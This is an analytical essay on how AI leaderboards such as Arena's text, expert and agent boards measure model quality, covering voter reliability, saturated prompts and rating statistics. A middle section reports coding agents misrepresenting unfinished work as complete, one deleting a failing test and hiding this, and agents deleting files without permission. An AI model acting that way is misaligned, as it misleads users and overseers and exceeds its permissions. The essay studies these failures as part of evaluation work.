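Defenders can also reply that the vote does not need to track accuracy. Arena's founders took this position in slides from 2024, in which LMSYS called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". LMArena later described human preferences as subjective, diverse, complex and essential to building better AI.

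*Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, gives a reason to defer to users. Only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it, so the study treats the winning answer as the one that suited the user better, not necessarily the correct one. When three experts re-judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. If the users are the authority on their own needs, some of the disagreements are the experts' mistakes.

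This is a good defence of votes on wedding speeches, bedtime stories and the tone of a difficult email, but it is hard to reconcile with Condorcet's argument. Jury theorems apply only where some fact independent of the vote makes one option correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. If users cannot be wrong about which answer is better, more votes measure their preferences more precisely but imply nothing about capability. Aggregation may correct users' errors if they can be wrong, but then their preference does not determine which answer is better. Arena asks for the better answer without saying whether it means the one voters prefer or the one that is better by some independent standard, and voters may understand the request differently.

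Users know better than anyone whether a model satisfied them, but research on flattery shows that they have less authority on whether it is reliable. A model's agreement with them is poor evidence of its reliability, yet it can raise their opinion of the model. In the two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a model that affirmed their views about 9% higher in quality than those of a model that did not, and they had more confidence in the flattering model's ability. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective AI persona an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version also scored higher for satisfaction than the most flattering one, so more flattery did not always mean higher satisfaction.

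Users also vote before they have had much chance to act on an answer. The voter in Surge AI's cake-pan example could reasonably find the winning answer clearer or more helpful in tone. But anyone who followed it and poured the batter for the large rectangular pan into the small round one would discover the mistake only after voting.

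## The view that people should be asked about harder prompts and finished work

People who hold the third position want rankings to reflect what users learn from using an answer. They accept that votes on ordinary chats no longer separate the best models well, but they think human judgment still works on harder prompts and finished work. One proposal is to count only votes on hard prompts, where strong models still fail. Arena built its Arena Expert leaderboard on this idea in November 2025. Another proposal is to give a model a real job and record how the job turns out, which is the basis of Arena's Agent Arena leaderboard, built in June 2026. Arena's rival Surge AI has a similar aim for Antidote, which is meant to identify the answer a user would still be glad of a month later.

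### Where strong models still fail

Harder prompts can help only if the best models still get some of them wrong. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) looked for such prompts in data from Arena, where he works. He measured how often users voted that both answers were bad in battles between the top 25 models. The share was about 17% to 20% before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest period.

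Prompts that call for expertise leave models more room to improve. In expert software tasks, users rejected both answers in 23.5% of battles in the second quarter of 2024 and in 13% in the first quarter of 2026. This rate improved less in medicine, finance and law than in mathematics and physics. Gostev warns that users now make harder requests, so the rate can rise even while the models get better. The rate also includes only failures that users notice. If both answers contain the same mistake and the voter misses it, the vote goes to one of them.

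Specialist marking suggests that unnoticed failures could be common in professional work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax gives agents 50 assignments with 1,789 client files in total, and an attempt passes if it meets 95% of a marking scheme. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. Surge AI has a commercial reason to publish low scores, and these assignments are much longer than most chat prompts, but the benchmark is still far from saturated.

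The tax results also show that difficulty alone does not separate models. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 9.6% of attempts and trails the leader by 1.2 points, little more than half an assignment out of 50. Pass-or-fail grading is as uninformative about which model is better when almost every attempt fails as when almost every attempt succeeds.

### How Arena Expert selects its votes

Before they launched the Expert board, Arena's founders were already looking for prompts that separate models. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a way to build a benchmark from prompts on the site. The benchmark was meant to separate models reliably, reflect what people prefer in real use and change often enough that developers could not train for it. But a test can separate models clearly and still rank them in the wrong order.

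Arena Expert is a separate set of ratings that Arena calculates only from votes on prompts it considers expert-level. Arena selects these prompts after people have voted, so the voting process is unchanged. Arena said it wanted to test models on problems from real work in many disciplines. When Gostev kept only expert prompts from battles between the top 25 models, about 40,000 of nearly six million prompts remained.

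Arena describes the selected prompts as the hardest ones "from expert users", but neither its analysis of the category nor Gostev's talk mentions any check on voters' qualifications. A difficult prompt is some evidence that its author knows the field. But a detailed question about a lease might come from a property lawyer, who can probably judge the answers, or from a tenant who has pasted in the landlord's letter and probably can't.

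A platform can also find out what its voters do for a living. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, studied 108,176 prompts from battles on its comparison site, Showdown. It took users' most recent job titles from their résumés and had a language model sort the titles into professions. With these records, a leaderboard could count only accountants' votes on accounting, but it would also have to match each prompt to the voter's field. Otherwise, it would still count a surgeon's vote on a tax question.

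### What the expert ratings showed

Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' ratings on expert prompts with their ratings on general prompts, using data from 1 December 2025. It applied style control and left out models rated below 1,300. A model's "expert advantage" is its expert rating minus its general rating. Two models with almost the same general rating had very different expert ratings.

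| Model | General rating | Expert rating | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (non-thinking) | 1,460 | 1,545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 | −25 |

Grok 4.1 would win about 51% of decisive votes against Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts but about 35% on expert prompts, according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

"Thinking" models, Arena's name for reasoning models, had a median expert advantage of +15, compared with −9 for other models. We would expect this if the third position is right, because working through a problem should matter more when the problem is hard. But newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI also did better with experts than older ones, so part of the difference may come from other improvements. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a larger advantage without thinking (+85) than with it (+52).

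GPT-4.5, the model whose jokes and poems Karpathy preferred, had an expert advantage of −17. He could still be right that people with better taste would appreciate it, since expertise in engineering or law is no guide to taste in comedy. But "better judges" can mean either experts or people with better taste, and the two groups may favour different models.

A single model's expert advantage means little because the zero point of each rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 20 points to every expert rating, every expert advantage would rise by 20. The difference between two models' advantages is still meaningful because the added points cancel out. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 110 points relative to Grok 4.1 when the prompts changed to expert ones.

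Arena concluded that expert rankings separate the best models much better than general ones. A pair of models chosen for their close general ratings cannot establish this, because almost any second measure will widen some small gaps and shrink some larger ones. Suppose one model has a general rating of 1,480 and an expert advantage of −15, while another has a rating of 1,440 and an advantage of +25. They are 40 points apart on the general board but tied on the expert one. A fairer test would compare the spread of all the top models on both boards, allowing for the margin of error on each.

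Those margins are wider on the expert board because it uses fewer votes. If one vote in twenty concerned an expert prompt, a new model with a margin of 10 points on the text leaderboard would have a margin of about 45 points on the expert board. That is too small to explain a swing of 110 points by itself, but large enough to make differences of 10 or 20 points between neighbouring models unreliable. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all released stronger models since December 2025, so these results help assess whether the method works but don't show which model leads now.

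### When the prompt is too hard for the voter

Harder prompts may lower the detection rate, but a simple formula shows how far it can fall before they stop helping. Let s be the share of saturated prompts and d the detection rate on the rest. If voters who see no difference split evenly, the better model's share of the votes is

s/2 + (1 − s) × d

When s and d are both 90%, as in the earlier example, the better model gets 54% of the votes. Suppose a filter for hard prompts cuts the saturated share to 40%.

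| Detection rate on hard prompts | Better model's share of votes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 74% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 47% |

The detection rate could drop from 90% to 57% before the hard prompts separated the models less than the easy ones did, which is a point in favour of the remedy. But the requirement is stricter once lost votes are counted: if only one vote in twenty passes the filter, the detection rate must stay near 80% for the expert board to distinguish the two models as reliably as the full set of votes does. And if voters on hard prompts are wrong more often than right, a stricter filter makes the ranking worse.

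Gostev's other project illustrates how that could happen. He wrote roughly 155 questions that sound technical but make no sense, and tested whether models would object. One asks how much of the variation in a team's software release frequency comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. A Claude Sonnet model replied, "You can't meaningfully measure this." A Gemini model objected at first but then called both features strong indicators of a team's engineering culture. According to Gostev, the GPT and Gemini models he tested went along with the nonsense about half the time.

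He knew the questions were nonsense because he wrote them that way. A user who asked one in earnest would not know, and might well prefer an answer written as if the question made sense. Such a prompt could also look expert-level because it uses statistical terms. Arena's votes alone cannot show how often this happens. Researchers could find out by taking expert prompts with known answers, collecting votes from the people who normally vote on such prompts, and checking whether expert ratings predict accuracy better than general ratings do.

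### How Agent Arena replaces votes with outcomes

Users of Agent Arena ask an agent to do a whole job, such as fixing a program or writing a report, and can then try out the result, as voters on the web development board can with a website. Each user works with a single agent, and Arena chooses its model at random. Arena ranks the models by measuring what happens during the sessions, not by pairwise votes. At the launch in June 2026, it used five signals.

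- Confirmed success was the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task.
- Praise versus complaint compared the number of messages praising the work with the number complaining about it.
- Steerability was whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix something after a correction.
- Bash recovery was how many further commands the agent needed after one of its commands had failed. Bash is a program for running typed commands on a computer.
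- Tool hallucination was whether the agent tried to use a tool that did not exist.

Random assignment matters because users would otherwise choose models to suit the job. Suppose model A succeeds at 90% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones, while model B succeeds at 85% and 50%. Although A is better at both, if users give A four hard jobs for every easy one and B four easy jobs for every hard one, A will succeed 66% of the time and B 78%. Random assignment gives both models about the same mixture. With equal numbers of easy and hard jobs, A succeeds 75% of the time and B 67.5%.

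Arena uses these sessions to estimate each model's "treatment effect" (a term from medical trials) on each signal. This is the average outcome when that model directs the agent, minus the expected average outcome with a model drawn at random from the leaderboard. If users confirm success in 70% of sessions with model A and would do so in 60% with a randomly drawn model, A's effect on that signal is +10 percentage points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight. In the June version, it averaged each model's effects across the five signals and called the result "net improvement".

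The score therefore depends on the other models on the leaderboard, as a Bradley-Terry rating does. If several strong models join, the average rises and an unchanged model's score falls. But users only have to judge whether the work they received was satisfactory, whereas a Bradley-Terry rating requires someone to compare two answers.

### How far apart the agents are

The best models were also close together on the first scale. Arena's overall leaderboard of 13 August covered 49 models and about 1.8 million sessions (Arena, 2026). Claude Opus 5 (High) was first with +12.19%, Claude Fable 5 (High) second with +12.01% and Claude Opus 5 (Max) third with +11.95%. "High" and "Max" are settings for how much effort a model spends on a task. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol was fourth with +10.86%.

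Arena calculates 95% intervals for its estimates, but the August list gives only the scores, so the margin of error has to be estimated roughly. If sessions were split evenly, each model would have about 36,600, and a yes-or-no signal measured in that many sessions has a margin of about half a percentage point. Averaging several signals would narrow the margin, while sessions without any feedback would widen it. The 0.24 points between first and third place could easily be due to chance, but the lead over models several places lower, such as GPT 5.5 (High) with +7.73%, is too large to be chance.

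Arena redefined its signals and introduced a new index on 18 November. Its *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, ranked 69 models on about 1.06 million coding sessions and placed Claude Fable 5.2 well ahead of the others.

| Model | Coding Index | Task completion score | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
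| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), preliminary | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,315 | 1,276 | $4.71 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |

First and tenth place are 224 points apart on this coding leaderboard, compared with 26 on the same day's text leaderboard. The two gaps are not comparable, because the coding scores come from agent signals and the formula for pairwise votes does not apply to them. The list again gives no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the order from third to sixth place is reliable.

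The top three models in the table are within 12 points of each other on task completion, and Claude Fable 5.2 is second. Most of its 107-point lead on the index must therefore come from the other signals, which are praise and complaints, steerability, and reliability with bash commands. Those may matter a great deal to someone who works with an agent all day, but the lead does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 finishes far more jobs than its rivals.

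### Signals that needed repair

Behaviour is no easier to interpret than votes, and Arena has already had to correct two of its signals. Until 30 September, steerability counted only the moments after a user had corrected the agent, so a model could earn credit only after making a mistake, and more mistakes gave it more chances. Arena said this hid an advantage of the newest models, which need fewer corrections. It now assesses every turn it can judge. The small gaps between the top models in August may partly reflect the old definition.

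Bash recovery had a similar flaw, because it left out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Its rules also counted some harmless results, such as a search that found nothing, as failures. Since 12 October, a language model has decided whether each command failed, and Arena counts failures per command. The change moved many models' scores. It also brought an AI judge into a system meant to rely on people and observed events. In a separate study, Arena found that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans do. A judge has less room for favouritism when it decides whether a command failed than when it picks the better of two essays, but some risk remains.

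Random assignment does not prevent the bias that can arise when only some users leave feedback. Suppose two models each satisfy 80% of their users. With model A, half of all users click a feedback button, whether they are satisfied or not, so its measured success rate is 80%. With model B, half of the satisfied users click, but only a quarter of the dissatisfied ones do, because the others give up and leave. If Arena counts only the tasks with a click, B's measured rate is 89%. B scores higher because its abandoned tasks are not counted, even though both models received equally difficult tasks.

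### Approval of unfinished work

Three of the original five signals depended on the user's reaction, so they can be wrong in the same way as a vote. The sessions are also too long for most people to check in full. Arena reports that agents wrote 40.3 million lines of code in one week, or about 1,000 per coding session. A user can run the program and see whether it does what they wanted, which is far better evidence than a first impression of two chat answers. But they are less likely to notice that it will fail on unusual input or that it lacks a security check.

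Error messages from the computer can't be swayed by an agent's charm, as human voters can. However, an agent can run every command without an error and still build the wrong thing.

Some agents also hide what they have left undone. Arena reports that agents usually address every part of a multi-part request, and that when they fall short, they most often leave one part incomplete. Less often, an agent presents the job as finished when it could have mentioned the gap, which Arena calls "bluffing". The user may then click "approve" on work they would have rejected had they known.

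An outside study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one case, an agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It deleted a test that kept failing, then reported that it had converted the tests and put a tick beside the claim. The agent's reasoning mentioned the deletion, but the section of its report with that claim did not.

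A rate of 2% is low for an individual user but large compared with the gaps between the best models. Suppose one model misrepresents its success in 2% more of its tasks than a rival does, and its users approve all of that work. Its confirmed success would be two points too high. Averaged over five signals, this would add 0.4 points to its net improvement, enough to raise its rank in August, when 0.24 points separated first and third place. The error would be larger if users also praised the work.

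### What the Alignment Index adds

Arena introduced a separate ranking for this kind of failure on 8 October 2026. The Alignment Index compares 27 models over about 90,000 real agent sessions. It measures what Arena calls unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, so an agent can lose credit for a false report even if the user was happy with it. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but that even the best deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

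This kind of checking is possible because an agent leaves a record of its actions. If it reports that it ran the tests, the list of its commands shows whether it did. Comparing the report with the record doesn't require judging the quality of the code or knowing whether the user approved of it. Chat voting has no equivalent check, because an ordinary answer rarely comes with a log of how the model arrived at it.

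GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the index's highest scorers, but on the coding leaderboard in November, Claude Opus 5.5 came second, GPT-6.1 Sol came 13th and Grok 4.7 was not in the top 15. The coding leaderboard does not list honesty among its signals, so anyone choosing an agent has to consult both.

Comparing an agent's report with the record of its actions reveals false statements about what it did, but not honest mistakes about the subject. A tax agent might read every client file, describe its work truthfully and still apply the wrong rule to a partnership. Every command would succeed, there would be nothing for the Alignment Index to count, and a client who knew little about tax would probably approve the return. The client might learn of the error only when the tax authority wrote back, long after the session had ended.

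## Why the top ratings are bunched together

The ten highest-rated models on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 were within 26 points of one another, from Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 to Claude Opus 4.7 at 1,501. These ratings are compressed only if the same models differ much more on other measures of capability, and some of them do.

### The leaderboards in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Arena rated them at 1,503 and 1,502. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Fable 5.2 at 1,503 ± 9 on 5,216 votes and Opus 4.6 at 1,503 ± 3 on 84,188. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(9² + 3²), or about 9.5 points. Even if Fable 5.2 were 9.5 points ahead, voters would choose it over Opus 4.6 only about 51% of the time.

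The two models score far apart on benchmarks. In August, the research group Epoch AI scored Opus 4.6 at 155.6 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval from 152.3 to 163.1. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it gave Fable 5.2 a record 174. The 18-point difference is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and its GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

| Model | Capabilities Index | Text rating, 22 November |
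|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 1,458 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 155.6 | 1,503 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 156.3 | 1,501 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 161.0 | 1,504 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 174 | 1,502 |

Index points and rating points are different units, but the relation between them changes partway down the table. Ratings rise by 45 points over the first six index points and do not rise over the next 18. Anthropic made the last four models, so differences between companies' house styles are unlikely to be the main reason their ratings are level. Effort settings do not explain the level ratings either, because Fable 5.2 had the highest setting on the text board and its rating still did not rise. However, Epoch's intervals for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 overlap, so only the index increase to Fable 5.2 is clearly large.

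The order of the models further down the board also differs between the two measures. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o ranked 101st, ahead of GPT-5.2 (High) at 108th and GPT-5 (High) at 113th. Epoch scores GPT-5.2 at 153.8 and a slightly older version of GPT-4o at 129.3. GPT-6 Astra held the index record, at 169, until Fable 5.2 overtook it, but no OpenAI model was in the top 15 for text.

Ratings are much more spread out on the web development board. In the same week, its top ten ranged from 1,824 to 1,743, a span of 81 points. That board uses the same formula, so its first-placed model would beat the tenth about 61% of the time, compared with 54% on the text board.

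The top score has also risen faster in web development than in text. From early August to late November, the top web development score rose 119 points from the 1,705 reported by IT之家, while the top text score rose 18 points, from 1,509 to 1,527. Models that were present throughout kept nearly the same ratings, which is some evidence that the scales themselves did not drift much. Opus 4.6 went from 1,505 to 1,503 on text, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max went from 1,668 to 1,670 on web development.

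One pair of models shows the same contrast in a single week. According to IT之家's figures for the week to 6 September, Claude Fable 5.1 led its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, by 133 points on websites (1,762 ± 16 against 1,629 ± 8) and trailed it by 3 points on text (1,504 ± 11 against 1,507 ± 5). The comparison is not quite fair, because Fable 5.1 ran at "max" effort and Arena's text list labels Fable 5 as "high". Claude Opus 5 scored 1,688 on websites at max effort and 1,661 at high, so the setting may add roughly 27 points. If Fable 5.1 gained a similar amount, more than 100 points of its website lead would remain.

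The subject of the prompts does not seem to explain the contrast. About 3.1 million text votes, roughly a third of the total, concern software and IT services. In Arena's separate ranking for those votes, the top ten span 18 points, even less than on the full board. People who chat about code are comparing two written answers, while those who vote on websites compare finished products that either work or don't.

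Arena also lists some models with and without reasoning. Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 with it and 1,496 without, and Opus 4.7 scored 1,501 and 1,494. A seven-point gap means voters prefer the reasoning version 51% of the time. Reasoning can make a large difference on hard problems, so either few text prompts need it or voters seldom notice what it adds.

### How a real difference shrinks to a few points

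A large difference in capability can produce a small rating gap if it seldom affects the answers and voters often miss it when it does. Suppose that only 10% of prompts separate two models. On those prompts, the stronger model gives the better answer 80% of the time, and voters pick the better answer 65% of the time. On the other 90%, the two models answer equally well and voters split evenly. The stronger model would then win about 51% of all votes, which corresponds to a gap of about 6 Elo points.

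On the separating prompts, the stronger model can win a vote in two ways.

- Its answer is better and the voter recognises this, which happens in 0.80 × 0.65 = 52% of battles.
- Its answer is worse and the voter gets it wrong, which happens in 0.20 × 0.35 = 7% of battles.

The stronger model therefore wins 59% of the votes on these prompts. Its share of all votes is

0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.509

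A win rate of 50.9% is worth about 6 rating points. More generally, if q is the share of prompts that separate the models, a is how often the stronger model gives the better answer on those prompts, and d is the detection rate, then

win rate = ½ + ½ × q × (2a − 1) × (2d − 1)

The three terms multiply, so one small term shrinks the gap even if the others are large. The next table holds a at 80% and varies the prompts and the voters.

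| Prompts that separate the models | Detection rate | Stronger model's share of votes | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 50.9% | 6 |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 21 |
| 100% | 65% | 59% | 63 |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 241 |

With these inputs, perfect voters would only widen the gap from 6 points to 21, because nine out of ten of their votes would still be on prompts where there was no difference to detect. Better prompts would widen it more, provided that voters could judge the answers as well as before. Revealing the full difference between the models would require both changes. The inputs are illustrative, but the 6-point gap they produce is close to the 7 points that separate the two versions of Opus 4.6.

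A gap this small is also easy to reverse. Suppose that voters lean slightly towards the weaker model on saturated prompts, so that it gets 52% of those votes and the stronger model gets 48%. The stronger model's overall share becomes

0.90 × 0.48 + 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.491

The better model is now 6 points behind. A leaning of one percentage point would have produced a tie. The leaning has so much influence because it affects the 90% of votes cast on saturated prompts, which don't separate the models, while the difference in quality affects only the other 10%.

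### How many votes a small gap needs

Lee gives a standard formula for the number of votes needed to detect a preference. If δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, then a test at the usual 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting it with about

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

decisive votes between the two models. Halving the distance quadruples the votes. Many researchers accept an 80% chance of detection, for which the 2.63 becomes 1.96.

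| Rating gap | Win rate | Votes for an 80% chance of detection | Votes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 points (first to tenth, web development) | 61.4% | 150 | 200 |
| 26 points (first to tenth, text) | 53.7% | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| 6 points (the example above) | 50.9% | 24,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 point | 50.1% | 950,000 | 1,270,000 |

Claude Fable 5.2 had 5,216 text votes across all its opponents when it entered the ranking. Arena does not need 24,000 direct votes for each pair, because the Bradley-Terry fit also uses both models' results against everyone else. But it still needs many votes for each model. A model with about 45,000 votes has a margin of error of around 4 points. For two such models, the margin on the difference is about 5.7 points, so a gap of 6 would barely exceed it. By the time two models have that many votes, their developers may have replaced both.

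Sampling error cannot be the cause of the bunching, because it pushes some models up and others down by chance, which makes ratings look more spread out than they are. With unlimited votes, the top ten would probably be slightly closer together. But sampling error does make their order uncertain. Under Arena's rule for rank spreads, every model from fifth to tenth place on the November text board could be as high as third.

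Lee's main warning is that an inconclusive comparison does not show that two models are equal. In Chatbot Arena data, Lee found 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. In the typical pair, the better model won about 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect that difference. Six pairs had win rates between 40% and 60%, and the typical one of these needed about 500 votes. The close pairs stayed close as more votes came in. Win rates among today's top ten models all fall within that 40% to 60% range, so the typical pair in Lee's data is a poor guide to them.

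The formula also shows how much saturated prompts raise the number of votes needed. In the example with a 6-point gap, the stronger model wins 59% of the votes on the prompts that separate the models, so about 240 votes on those prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If Arena could tell in advance which prompts those are and discard the rest, it would have to collect about 2,400 votes to get those 240, since one prompt in ten separates the models. It needs 24,000 when it counts every prompt. Arena Expert is an attempt to identify the useful prompts in advance.

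Lee's results give some reason for caution about how much selection can achieve. Lee proves that when differences between models are spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no way of dividing the votes among those kinds does substantially better than following their natural proportions. Selection helps when a few kinds of prompt hold most of the information, which was uncommon in Lee's data. A small set of revealing prompts could still be scattered across every topic, but those would be harder to pick out with a filter.

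Another option is to use carefully written questions, which Lee argues produce clearer preferences. Lee compares Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions designed to separate models. For model pairs that appeared in both, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena. But the typical margin was not larger on MT-Bench, where the better model won about 79% of decisive votes, compared with 82% on Chatbot Arena. A slightly larger share of pairs were also close on MT-Bench. The lower variation is useful, but these figures do not show that designed questions separate strong models.

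### When two votes decide first place

Another test is to count how many votes would have to be removed to change the leader. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a quick way to find the most influential votes. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the whole ranking to check whether the order has changed.

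Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses to much lower-ranked models, Vicuna-13B (43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). In a Bradley-Terry fit, a loss lowers a rating in proportion to how unexpected it was, so losing to a very weak model can count for almost twice as much as losing to an equal. A strong AI judge also rated both votes as unusual and predicted that a typical user would have chosen the other answer.

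| Data | Results removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases. Removing two random votes from Arena would almost certainly leave the order unchanged, so two careless users are unlikely to decide a leaderboard by accident. The finding is mainly another sign that first and second place were practically tied. The basketball data support this reading, since NBA results do not depend on anyone's ability to judge quality, and a tiny share of games still decided which team came first.

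Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings were more robust because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. But it also covered only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may simply have been further apart. They found that rankings were more fragile when the scores were closer. Confidence intervals only partly protect against this fragility. In some of the datasets, one model was the sole leader even after allowing for the intervals, but it lost that status when the researchers removed a small share of the votes.

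All these data come from older models, so the exact numbers do not apply to the current boards. But this kind of fragility should be common wherever ratings are bunched. Which model ranks first is therefore a poor basis for a decision, even when the ranking as a whole is sound.

### Ties as a sign of easy prompts

Tang and colleagues examined about 160,000 battles from three Arena datasets, covering text, web search and images, and found that between 30% and 40% ended in a draw. The usual ratings treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good, but Tang and colleagues suspected that it more often reflects the prompt.

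Researchers tested rating systems with draws no longer changing the ratings. Each system went through the battles in order and predicted every result, including draws, before receiving the vote. Ignoring draws in the ratings improved predictions by about 0.5% to 3%, depending on the system, while leaving out the same number of battles at random brought no improvement. The gain is small, but it is hard to explain if draws are good evidence that two models are equal.

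Next, they had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with the lowest difficulty rating. If a third of other battles ended in draws, about 46% of battles on these prompts would. Draws were also 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts, where two correct answers tend to be the same. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer between the most unequal pairs.

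This is some of the best evidence for saturation, but the effect appeared only at the very bottom of the difficulty scale, and prompts with higher ratings did not differ reliably from one another. If easy prompts were the only cause of draws, the share of draws should have kept falling as difficulty rose. Some draws on hard prompts may occur because both answers are poor or voters cannot judge them. Lee also found that draws were concentrated among pairs with small margins, which fits the traditional reading better. Lee's result and that of Tang and colleagues can both be right, because Lee looked at margins within well-sampled pairs, while Tang and colleagues looked at differences in overall rating.

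Counting draws as half a win also brings ratings closer together. Suppose the stronger model wins 35% of battles, loses 30% and draws 35%. With draws included, it scores 52.5%, a rating gap of 17 points. With only decisive votes, it wins 54%, a gap of 27 points. Neither is the true gap, because the first measures how often a user would be better served by the stronger model and the second measures how often voters with a preference choose it.

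Since May, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats. These votes include no draws, because Arena leaves out any battle in which the user skips the vote. If saturation is an important cause of the bunching, the lack of draws and the harder prompts in these chats should both widen the gaps between ratings. The gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard grew from 15 points in early September to 26 in late November, but by then new models from Google and Meta had taken the top four places, so the change in votes may not be the reason.

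### Different causes of the same gap

Several quite different situations can produce the same rating gap. In each row of the next table, the stronger model wins 50.9% of votes, which puts it 6 rating points ahead.

| Situation | Prompts that separate the models | Stronger model better on those | Detection rate | Leaning on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal models | 100% | 51.8% | 75% | – |
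| Saturated prompts | 2% | 95% | 100% | none |
| Weak detection | 100% | 80% | 51.5% | – |
| Offsetting style | 10% | 80% | 95% | 2 points to the weaker model |

More votes would not show which row is correct, so the evidence has to come from comparisons between boards, prompts and groups of voters.

The models may be nearly equal at chat even though they differ elsewhere. The Capabilities Index cannot rule this out because it measures performance on benchmarks with checkable answers, and someone who wants a recipe or a polite letter may get no benefit from the skills that raise those scores. If Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on programming and long agent tasks, their new models could have improved there and stayed level in conversation. Two results fit this explanation. Fable 5.1 gained on websites but not on text, and OpenAI had four models in the web development top ten in a week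 when it had none at the top of the text board. Gemini 4 Carbon shows the reverse pattern, with first place on text and fourth on websites, 55 points behind the leader.

If the top ratings are close because developers have neglected chat, the answers could still be much better, and a company that worked on them could open up a lead. Saturated prompts leave little room for this because the answers are already acceptable. Google may have opened such a lead, since Gemini 4 Carbon is 24 points above Opus 4.6, which led or nearly led the text board for much of the year. A more appealing style could equally explain the gap.

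Saturation fits the excess of draws on very easy prompts and the fall, to about 9%, in how often users reject both answers in battles between leading models. It fits the software category less well, because software questions should be harder on average than everyday requests, yet the best models are rated closer together there. Perhaps most software questions that people ask in a chat window are now easy for these models. If not, something else is keeping the ratings close.

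Weak detection could explain why the software ratings are so close, since voters may have trouble telling which of two plausible pieces of code will fail. It could also explain why the ratings spread out on websites, where voters see the result. The web development board is evidence against the strong sceptical claim that people cannot separate models more capable than themselves. Most voters could not have built the winning websites, but they still clearly separated Fable 5.1 from Fable 5. However, building a website is also a longer and harder task than answering a chat prompt, so the models probably differ more on it. Because the two boards differ in both their prompts and how easy the results are to judge, comparing them cannot show which difference matters more.

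Letting voters see results evidently does not guarantee a clear preference. Lee also analysed BigCodeArena, where users can run the code before they vote. In 41% of the comparisons there, the win rate was between 40% and 60%, a much larger share than on Chatbot Arena. The two sets of models differ, so this is not a clean test of how seeing results affects votes.

Voters' shared liking for long answers or friendly phrasing narrows the gap between two models' ratings only when the weaker model has the more appealing style, and it widens the gap when the stronger model does. The weaker model may have the more appealing style in particular pairs, such as the old version of GPT-4o and the later GPT-5 models that rank below it. But for style to explain why the four Claude models in the first table have such close ratings, each of the three later versions would have had to lose about as much through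 style as it gained through substance. That is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

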